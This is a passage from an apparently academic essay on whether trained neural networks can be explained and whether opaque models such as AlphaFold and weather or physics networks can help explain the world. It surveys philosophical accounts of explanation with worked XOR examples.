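Buijsman also discusses explanations by constraint, which show that something could not have been otherwise, rather than following the steps of a calculation. One of his examples is about fairness. Suppose that 20 out of 100 women and 10 out of 100 men carry a disease. We want a test that flags the same share t of carriers in both groups, the same share f of non-carriers in both groups, and the same number of women and men. It flags 20t + 80f women and 10t + 90f men. These numbers are equal only if t = f, but then the test is useless because it flags healthy people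 at the same rate as carriers, so no amount of training will produce a good test that meets all three conditions.

The proof that XOR needs a hidden layer is an explanation of this kind. It shows why every network without one fails, which a list of weights from a single failed network could not do. This explanation has no steps to give it a direction, but Buijsman accepts that different mathematical explanations may get their direction from different things.

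### What a person can do with it

Henk de Regt's account of understanding, unlike the accounts so far, mentions the person who receives the explanation. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and is free of contradictions. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation.

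Someone who knows that the XOR network adds its inputs and subtracts twice any excess over one can pass this test. For the input (1, 0.9), they can say at once that the output will be close to 0, because the total is nearly 2. (The exact output is 1.9 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.1.) Someone who has only the network's nine numbers has to do the calculation. Both people can deduce the output for (1, 1) in the same way, but on de Regt's account the second understands it less well.

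Intelligibility depends on a person's skills, so a network's engineer can understand it even if a doctor who uses it does not. Many philosophers see this as a reason to distinguish understanding from explanation. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't, but de Regt judges understanding by what they can foresee.

Páez, drawing partly on de Regt, proposes that people understand a machine learning system to the extent that they can use it successfully. An explanation doesn't have to be strictly true to provide this understanding, and a simpler model of the network may be "true enough". Someone who thinks the XOR network compares its inputs will predict the lamp correctly for every position of the two switches. That person seems to understand the network for that purpose, even though the first network doesn't compare anything.

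### Why a weight is 0.854

We can apply the same accounts to a weight. In the training run described earlier, w₁ started at 1, fell to 0.8 after the example (1, 1), and rose to 0.854 after (1, 0).

| Account | What would explain w₁ = 0.854 |
|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | The update rule, the starting values and the two examples in order entail it |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law about many training runs makes this value probable |
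| Causal-mechanical | Physical events in the computer changed what its memory stored, first to 0.8 and then to 0.854 |
| New mechanist | The computer twice calculated an output, an error and the slopes, and then changed the weights |
| Interventionist | Without (1, 0) the value would be 0.8, without (1, 1) it would be 1, and with half the learning rate it would be about 0.916 |
| Mathematical | The value is a function of the starting weights, the examples, their order and the learning rate |
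| Understanding-based | The output for (1, 0) was too low and h₁ was positive, so w₁ had to rise |

Most of these accounts work. The deduction is stronger than it was for the output, because the update rule applies to every weight in every network trained this way. The statistical account works poorly, because no law makes such an exact value probable. It works better for a less precise fact, such as the overall accuracy of the Pythia models, which varied little between random seeds.

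The interventionist explanation is the most informative for a single weight, because it separates the causes that mattered from the rest of the log. It also works for coarser questions about training. Buijsman gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Their training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and the accuracy gap became much smaller when developers added more dark-skinned ones. The makeup of the training data therefore explains why the gap was large rather than small, without mentioning any particular weight.

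The number of steps determines whether we can understand how a weight got its value. We can see without calculating that w₁ had to rise at the second step, but nobody could tell that way where a weight will be after the 143,000 updates in a Pythia model's training.

The direction of explanation is a little less of a problem here than it was for the output. Buijsman expects that someone who knew the starting weights, the procedure and the final weights could recover the training data. Søgaard's two-parameter network is a counterexample, because a huge number of orders of the training data lead to the same final weights. Yet someone who knows everything except one example may be able to work out the missing one, so we still need the order of the steps to tell which way the explanation runs.

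None of the entries in the table is an explanation of what the weight is for. We expect to be able to explain the parts of a clock or a bridge by their purpose, and we can explain the weights of the hand-built network that way. A trained weight has no such explanation, only a history of how training adjusted it.

### Does complexity make a network less explainable?

From the deductive-nomological, inductive-statistical, causal-mechanical and new mechanist accounts of explanation, Erasmus and colleagues draw what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which says that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the thing it explains any less explainable. If a result follows from one law, it also follows from ten smaller laws that together entail that law. Likewise, a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, or even make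 it a bad one, without stopping it from being an explanation.

This is hard to dispute for deductions. The last line of a derivation with 100,000 multiplications follows from the first as surely as it does in the derivation for the XOR network.

The thesis is less secure for statistical explanations. Suppose one fact about a patient makes a disease 80% likely, and a second relevant fact lowers this to 30%. Erasmus and colleagues say the more complex explanation is less successful but still an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that we couldn't use a patient's BRCA1 mutation to explain her breast cancer if the cancer were less likely in people with such mutations than it actually is.

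Erasmus and colleagues use the thesis to distinguish three words that people often treat as synonyms. A network is explainable if there is an explanation of it, and understandable if a particular person can understand that explanation. Interpretation takes us from one explanation to another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be local, covering only some cases, or approximate. For example, y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ is a local interpretation of the XOR network, and it is exact while both hidden units are active. So Erasmus and colleagues think that engineers who say they have to choose between accuracy and explainability are really choosing between accuracy and understanding.

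### Four million pages

At 500 weights to a page, a model with two billion weights would fill four million pages, and a derivation of that length may be impossible for anyone to follow. Philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein hold that whether something is a good explanation depends partly on its audience and context. A critic who agrees with them can argue that a derivation nobody can follow doesn't explain anything to anyone.

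Erasmus and colleagues reply that we can't understand something without an explanation of it, but we can have an explanation without understanding it. Students often do this when they learn a proof before they see why it works. They are right that explanation doesn't have to require understanding just because understanding requires explanation, but this doesn't show that explanation is possible without understanding. The reply also doesn't address the critics' separate reason for their view, which is that the purpose of an explanation is to help somebody understand.

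The student's case also differs from ours because the student will probably understand the proof eventually, and the teacher already does. A closer comparison is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians had to leave part of the proof to a computer. They are confident that the theorem is true, but many would still like to know why.

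Páez argues that the claim that neural networks are explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means the actual causes of an output, known or not, because every output has causes. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true description of where the output came from. Erasmus and colleagues also reject the trivial version, because people who ask for explainable AI want a text that a scientist could give, not confirmation that causes exist.

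The four million pages fall between Páez's two options. An engineer can print them, so the claim isn't just about unknown causes, and every number in them is true. But they are no use to a rejected applicant, or even to the engineer. This supports Páez's other, more modest conclusion that the field should talk about understandable AI and judge its methods by what people can do with the results, because nobody needs a sense of "explanation" in which the problem was solved from the start.

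### When fewer patterns explain more

Complexity does count against an explanation on at least one major account, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. It starts from theories such as Newton's mechanics, which covers planets, tides and cannonballs with the same few laws. In his view, a good explanation derives many different facts from a few argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks and strict instructions for filling them in.

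Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, argues that the mammogram network fails this test. It covers only a narrow range of facts, images of breast tissue, and each of its huge number of weights counts as a separate premise. The patterns are strict enough, but there are too many of them for too few conclusions. Prasetya concludes that neural networks are explainable on the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues chose, but not on this one.

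Counting each weight as its own premise seems unfair, though. Newton's theory has patterns with blanks for the planets' masses, and nobody counts each mass as a separate pattern. We could treat the weights the same way and count one pattern, in which a unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies its activation function. Prasetya adds the condition that no smaller set of principles yields the weights. But the update rule is a very short pattern, and it yields all the weights when its blanks are filled with the starting values and the training data. Prasetya would probably answer that the data are enormous, which is true, but Kitcher counts the patterns and not what fills their blanks.

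The point about narrow range is the stronger part of the argument, at least for a single model. Erasmus and Brunet reply that networks can be explained in a way that should satisfy unificationists, and that interpretation methods can help unify theories of machine learning. The work on modular addition is a promising case, since one scheme covers networks of many sizes and designs.

*Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2020) argues that unificationist accounts fail to connect explanation with understanding in any interesting way. In *Unification and Explanation*, Schurz (2014) holds that showing something was to be expected from laws, citing causes and unifying different facts are all typical virtues of explanations, but that none of them is required of every explanation. If he is right, an account of a network can have only some of these virtues, and we may learn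 more by saying which ones it has than by asking whether it is an explanation.

### Giving reasons instead of calculations

Zerilli defends explanations that leave out the calculation. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer, we could follow the physics of its chips, or study its program and what each part is for. The third way, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. This is much quicker. A position may have 20 or 30 legal moves, and we can narrow these down to about four by asking what a sensible player would do.

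Zerilli argues that we can predict neural networks well by talking as if they had beliefs and desires, though he doesn't claim that they have them as we do. Suppose a network with 80 inputs and three hidden layers estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and we find that it rates people as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. We can then predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 won't get a high rating. A prisoner could also use the rule to challenge a rating, for example by arguing that age shouldn't count.

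According to Zerilli, an explanation like this is often good enough if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour well. We accept the same from people. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask for its reasons and don't examine the councillors' brains. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a network that takes over a decision from a person. He limits this argument to explanations used to judge whether a decision was justified.

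For (1, 1), such an explanation would be that the network is supposed to output 1 only when its inputs differ, and these inputs are the same. This explanation is short, predicts all four outputs, and works equally well for both XOR networks. It is enough for someone who wants to know whether 0 was the right answer. But they couldn't tell from it that the first network will output 1 when both inputs are 0.5.

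Zerilli argues that a network's "reasons" should be no less reliable than a person's, because simple networks have no hidden motives. But reasons can be wrong without deception. Claude, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it had used a different method. Zerilli could accept this, since he thinks an explanation doesn't have to match the calculation as long as it predicts the results. However, we usually find out where an explanation stops predicting the results only after it has failed.

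He does list cases that call for more. Engineers who have to repair a fault need to know how the system works inside. If many features matter about equally, a list of reasons has to be long to predict the output. Sometimes the reason is clear but makes no sense by itself. One system's rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat these patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only the rule might have sent them home.

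Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplified explanations in another way, by pointing out that scientists constantly learn from models they know to be false in some respects. Physics teachers explain how a ball rolls down a slope by ignoring friction, and their students do understand something about real balls. Fleisher is answering critics who say that a surrogate model only rationalises a network's decisions, because it computes something different and sometimes gives a different answer.

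The comparison shows that an explanation doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. How well it supports treating a particular surrogate as an explanation depends on what we know about the surrogate's errors. Physicists know that they have left out friction and roughly when that matters. With a surrogate for a large network, we may know how often its answers differ from the network's without knowing what the surrogate leaves out.

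### Four ways to lack an explanans

The claim that a trained network lacks an explanans can mean that none exists, that nobody knows it, that nobody can understand it, or that none exists at the level we are asking about. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

Every output of a trained network has an explanans, something that explains it, unless we define explanation as requiring understanding. The output follows from the network's weights and input, and the weights follow from their starting values, the training data and the order of the updates. Erasmus and colleagues are right that an explanans exists, even if we doubt that all four of their accounts of explanation fit neural networks.

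Whether anyone knows the explanans depends on what is being explained and on which records were kept. Engineers who have the weights can write out the arithmetic for any output. If nobody saved the random seed or the order of the data, the history of a weight is lost. For most of what large models can do, nobody yet knows which algorithm they use. This last case seems closest to what Srećković and colleagues have in mind. They say that tools for explaining AI could partly remove the obstacle in the not too distant future, if the tools work with the model's parameters and not just with trends in its inputs and outputs. An explanans that new tools might find already exists, even though we don't know it yet. Circuit tracing already provides parts of one.

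The arguments most strongly support the claim that nobody can grasp a complete explanans for a large network. The four million pages exist or could exist, but no one will ever take them in, because the finished model is too complex and its training too long. People can still grasp partial explanations, such as the reasons Zerilli describes and the circuit for closing a quotation mark, and they may learn to grasp more.

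Automatic reweighting matters most for the question of levels. There may be no answer to what the 0.854 is for, however good our tools are, because nobody gave it a purpose and it may have no separate job. We can't assume the same about larger parts of a network. Researchers who studied the networks that add on a clock face found circles, which gave them a description between the individual weights and the right answers. Nobody knew beforehand whether such a description existed. Other networks may not have one, and we can't tell in advance from the philosophical accounts of explanation which ones do.

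## Can a model nobody can explain still help to explain the world?

Scientists who use a neural network often care more about understanding the thing it predicts than about how the network works. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape, but biologists also want to know how the chain of amino acids folds into that shape, and the prediction doesn't show the order of the steps.

### Explanation as a late prediction

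On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, predicting an event and explaining it use the same kind of argument, and the main difference is when we give it. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. For example, the law and the magnet that explain why the steel ball bearing rolled would also have let us predict that it would.

We can often predict an event from something that doesn't explain it. The thesis therefore doesn't establish that an accurate neural network already has most of what an explanation needs. For example, we can predict a storm when a barometer's needle drops, although the needle has no effect on the weather. Falling air pressure moves the needle and comes before the storm. Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that a prediction only describes a future event, while an explanation has to do more. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, keeps only half of the thesis,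 that an explanation would have let us predict the event, or at least how likely it was.

Explanation and prediction are still connected in practice. Heather Douglas argued in 2009 that we should expect a scientific explanation to produce new and mostly successful predictions, and be suspicious of one that doesn't. Srećković, Berber and Filipović think machine learning disrupts this connection, because scientists can now get the predictions without the explanation.

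### A demon that doesn't know the laws

Srećković and colleagues argue that machine learning models are hard to use for explaining the world because they are opaque and built without regard to theory. They contrast these models with traditional statistics. A statistician studying people's heights might look at the data, choose a bell curve and describe it with two numbers that have clear meanings, the average and the spread. The engineers of a neural network instead choose a general design that suits many tasks, and training finds whatever patterns help with each one.

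The contrast is smaller than it looks if we want an explanation. As Beisbart notes, fitting a bell curve to people's heights doesn't explain why they have that distribution. The curve's average and spread describe the heights but don't identify the genes and diets that produced them.

A model can predict better by leaving out a real cause. Suppose a fertiliser adds 1 kilogram to a plot's harvest, but estimates from a noisy field trial are typically wrong by 3 kilograms. A model that ignores the fertiliser is wrong by only 1 kilogram, so it will usually predict better than a model that includes the estimate. Anyone who treated the better model as an explanation would conclude that the fertiliser does nothing. Del Giudice warns against this kind of inference in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*. Researchers often make predictive models unrealistic on purpose, to stop them from fitting accidents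 of the training data, and then forget this when they use the models to explain.

For this reason, Srećković and colleagues think that tools for explaining AI can remove only part of the obstacle. The tools give people better access to a model, but it was still built to predict rather than to explain.

To test how much we value explanation, Srećković and colleagues alter Laplace's demon so that it predicts the future from correlations in data instead of the laws of nature. People can see some of its internal processes but not all. They distinguish the demon from a clairvoyant because scientists designed its method on sound principles and so have some reason to trust it.

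Srećković and colleagues think explanations have a value beyond prediction, in science and in everyday life. If scientists wanted explanations only to make predictions, they could stop looking for them once they had a reliable way to predict. Srećković and colleagues forecast that science will divide into research that aims purely at prediction, using tools like machine learning, and research in which people continue to look for explanations. But a single project can include both. Particle physicists, for example, use neural networks to sort their data and theories to interpret the result.

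### Parameters without content

Boge, whose distinction between two kinds of opacity came up earlier, argues that a deep-learning model can't explain by itself because its parameters don't represent anything. He compares such models to the equation for a swing that gradually comes to rest, which in one common form is:

x″ + γx′ + ω²x = 0

For a weight on a spring, x is the weight's position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The number γ stands for friction and ω for how fast the weight would oscillate without friction. The equation can also describe a chemical whose concentration rises and falls, where γ and ω have different meanings.

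Boge's other example is a small XOR network. Its inputs can stand for the positions of switches, statements that are true or false, or currents in a circuit, and the meaning of the output changes with them. Whichever interpretation we choose, the weights are just numbers that training adjusts. Boge concludes that people give the model its meaning when they decide what its inputs and outputs stand for.

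A reviewer objected that researchers can match some units in image networks to edges or colours, so a network might contain its own model. Boge replied that models are tools people use, and that a model inside the network doesn't exist until scientists construct it. This is hard to accept for the networks that learned modular addition. Researchers supplied the trigonometry that describes the circles, but the networks were already using the circles to produce answers before anyone found them.

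The staircase with two switches supports a more limited version of Boge's argument: a unit can have a clear meaning and still leave out the mechanism we want to understand. We understood every unit of that network but still didn't know how the lamp was wired.

### Sorting signal from background

Boge thinks scientists can still learn about the world from such a model, in three steps. Before training, they decide what the inputs and outputs mean. They then establish what the trained model represents. Finally, they use other knowledge to connect what it represents to an underlying mechanism.

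In particle physics, the first step takes a lot of work. A detector produces electrical signals, from which physicists reconstruct particle tracks and properties such as momentum. If some of the expected energy is missing, they infer that a neutrino carried it away. They also have to classify each collision as signal, meaning it involves the particle they are looking for, or as background.

Physicists then want to know how much more likely a certain measurement is for signal than for background. A neural network can estimate this ratio. Physicists can't calculate it directly because the theory is too hard to solve, and the measurements have too many variables for them to simulate enough examples of each combination of values.

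Suppose they train a network on 1,000 simulated signal collisions, labelled 1, and 1,000 background collisions, labelled 0. In one small range of measurements, there are 80 signal collisions and 20 background ones. If the network gives all of them the same score s, the total squared error is:

80(s − 1)² + 20s²

This is smallest when s = 0.8, so training pushes the score towards the share of signal in that range. The ratio is then s/(1 − s) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so such measurements are four times as common in signal as in background. Physicists therefore know what the score represents, even if they can't follow how the network calculates it.

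In the third step, they apply the network to real collisions. Suppose they expect background alone to produce 100 collisions above a certain score, but they find 150. Chance typically changes a count of this size by about √100 = 10, so it is an unlikely explanation for the extra 50. A new particle could explain them, but so could a mistake in the simulated background. The network's scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so physicists have to rely on theories of how particles decay and on what they know about the detector.

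Beisbart thinks these steps are on the right track but not sufficient. In this example, physicists know what the network represents only from how they trained it, not from an explanation they found inside it. Connecting part of a network to a mechanism isn't enough either, because the network might not use that part to make its prediction.

The steps become much harder if physicists don't know what they are looking for. In that case, they can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. After training mostly on ordinary collisions, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, so they stand out. In 2020, Farina, Nakai and Shih found that this can work even if the training data include some of the unusual collisions, as long as there aren't too many.

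Boge worries that physicists could discover a new phenomenon this way without having the concepts to explain it. Physicists have faced this gap between discovery and explanation before. When the muon was discovered, Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" Michael Faraday took two decades to develop his concept of magnetic lines of force. Boge thinks the gap could be worse with a neural network because the features that made the collisions stand out may also be unknown. He presents this as a plausible future problem and gives no case where it has already happened.

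### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than opacity. She draws a comparison with a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971.

Schelling placed two types of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. A coin with eight neighbours therefore moves if two are of its own type and stays if three are. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule doesn't require a majority of a coin's neighbours to be of its own type.

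We can understand this result without following each coin, whether we use a computer or a real board. The model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation. To explain segregation in actual cities, researchers also needed evidence that people choose their homes in a similar way. The geographer William Clark provided limited evidence of this in the early 1990s.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for it in routine check-ups. The network may therefore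 rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which would weaken its link to the causes of disease.

The last network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also relied on grooming and poses, which are unrelated to that theory. In Sullivan's view, this network explains the least of the three because its link to the supposed cause is the weakest.

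The comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't rule out that opacity matters too. If three plants grow in the same poor soil and get different amounts of water, the water explains why one is taller than another, but all three might have grown taller in better soil. To test the effect of opacity, we would need to compare models that have equally good links but that people understand to different degrees.

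Schelling's model is also easier to understand than a neural network, because we know the rule each coin follows even if we don't know in advance where it will go. Sullivan accepts that we could explain very little with a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks we know more than this about neural networks, because engineers understand the training method and can use saliency maps to check which inputs matter. Whether that is enough depends on what we want to explain.

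### What a weather forecast leaves out

Beisbart asks whether someone who gets a correct prediction from a network understands why the predicted event happens. To understand this, they would need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and good reasons to accept it. They would also need to be able to use the explanation, for example to work out what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

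His main example is a 2021 weather model by Jonathan Weyn and colleagues. They combined 32 neural networks and got forecasts only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, while using almost no scientific knowledge about the weather. We can write one of these forecasts as an argument: the atmosphere is in a certain state now; its later state depends on its present one in the way the network calculates; so there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. The second premise may be accurate, but we can't tell whether it contains a law of nature or a cause, or only a useful correlation.

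Nobody could follow all the arithmetic in a conventional weather simulation either. But its programmers built it around the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so we know it contains laws that help to explain the weather. Beisbart concludes that the network poses a problem because we lack a description of what it does in terms of air, heat and pressure, not because its calculation is long.

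This is also his reply to Sullivan. We could have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather correctly, and therefore low link uncertainty, but still have no explanation. Sullivan could answer that she wants evidence about the causes or dependencies a model has found, not just about its accuracy. But then researchers have to identify them, and opacity makes that harder.

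Researchers sometimes find a law inside a network. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. However, they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

We can also learn about causes by running a model several times with different inputs. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a machine learning model of global temperature that reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human influence on the climate. We can take this as support for the claim that humans caused at least part of the warming without having to understand the model's internal calculations.

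The method can go wrong if the inputs leave out a cause. For example, a network trained to predict storms from barometer readings will predict a storm if we enter a lower reading, but pushing the barometer's needle down by hand won't cause a storm. In the climate case, scientists already had good reasons to think that greenhouse gases affect temperature. Beisbart adds that even a correctly identified cause is only part of an explanation, because the model doesn't show how the cause produces its effect.

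### Suggesting a hypothesis

Opacity matters less if scientists use a network only to decide what to investigate. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show those ideas are right. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that a network can be useful for discovery without anyone understanding it, as long as scientists justify the resulting claim in some other way.

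One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric measurements or by algebraic properties, and they suspected that the two were related. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from the geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that the signature and the measurements were connected.

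The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error, and found that three inputs mattered most. Mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots for which the first guess was wrong, so they improved it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a mathematician can check it without knowing that a network was used.

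Duede argues that the researchers didn't have to make the network less opaque to find the three inputs, because they examined only the input layer, which anyone can read. They could have found the same inputs more slowly, he says, by trying different combinations.

His other example is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. They measured accuracy by how often the network rated a place that had an aftershock as more likely to have one than a place that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the network's predictions. One was the maximum change in shear stress, the kind of stress that makes rock slide sideways.

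Duede's argument is stronger for the knots than for the earthquakes. A proof settles whether the conjecture is true, wherever the conjecture came from. The three physical quantities match the network's predictions, which may include mistakes. Before geophysicists can use these quantities to explain aftershocks, they need a physical reason for the connection between the two and tests on earthquakes that the network didn't learn from.

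Opacity can be a problem even in the context of discovery. Scientists can't follow up every idea, and an accurate network can make a poor idea look promising. If they understood why the network made its predictions, they might reject the idea before spending years on it.

### How a protein folds

Protein scientists have looked for clues of this kind in an earlier version of AlphaFold. In 2020, Andrew Senior and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients to study how it predicted the distances between amino acids. The method gradually changes the input from a neutral starting point to the real one and adds up the effects on the output, which shows how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.

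For amino acids in direct contact, the strongest contributions came from pairs within or between the local structures those amino acids belonged to, such as helices, where part of the chain forms a spiral. The network seemed to use information about local structures to work out the overall shape, although its input didn't list them.

This is useful information about the prediction, but it doesn't show how a protein folds. The network might use a helix to predict the position of another part of the chain even if the helix forms last. Biologists could use the result to form a hypothesis, for instance that certain local structures form early and guide the rest of the chain, but they would have to test it by observing proteins as they fold.

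The evidence linking AlphaFold to finished protein shapes is much better, because researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. On Sullivan's account, AlphaFold can therefore help to explain things that depend on the finished shape, such as why a drug fits one protein and not another. These comparisons provide no evidence about the steps by which a protein folds into that shape.

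In 2022, Boge and colleagues listed other questions that a protein's shape alone does not answer, such as which parts of the folded protein move and how that movement lets it carry cargo. Biologists may have learned more about folding since then, with or without AlphaFold's help. To credit AlphaFold with helping to explain folding, they would have to show that something they found in the network correctly predicts a protein's intermediate shapes as well as its final one.
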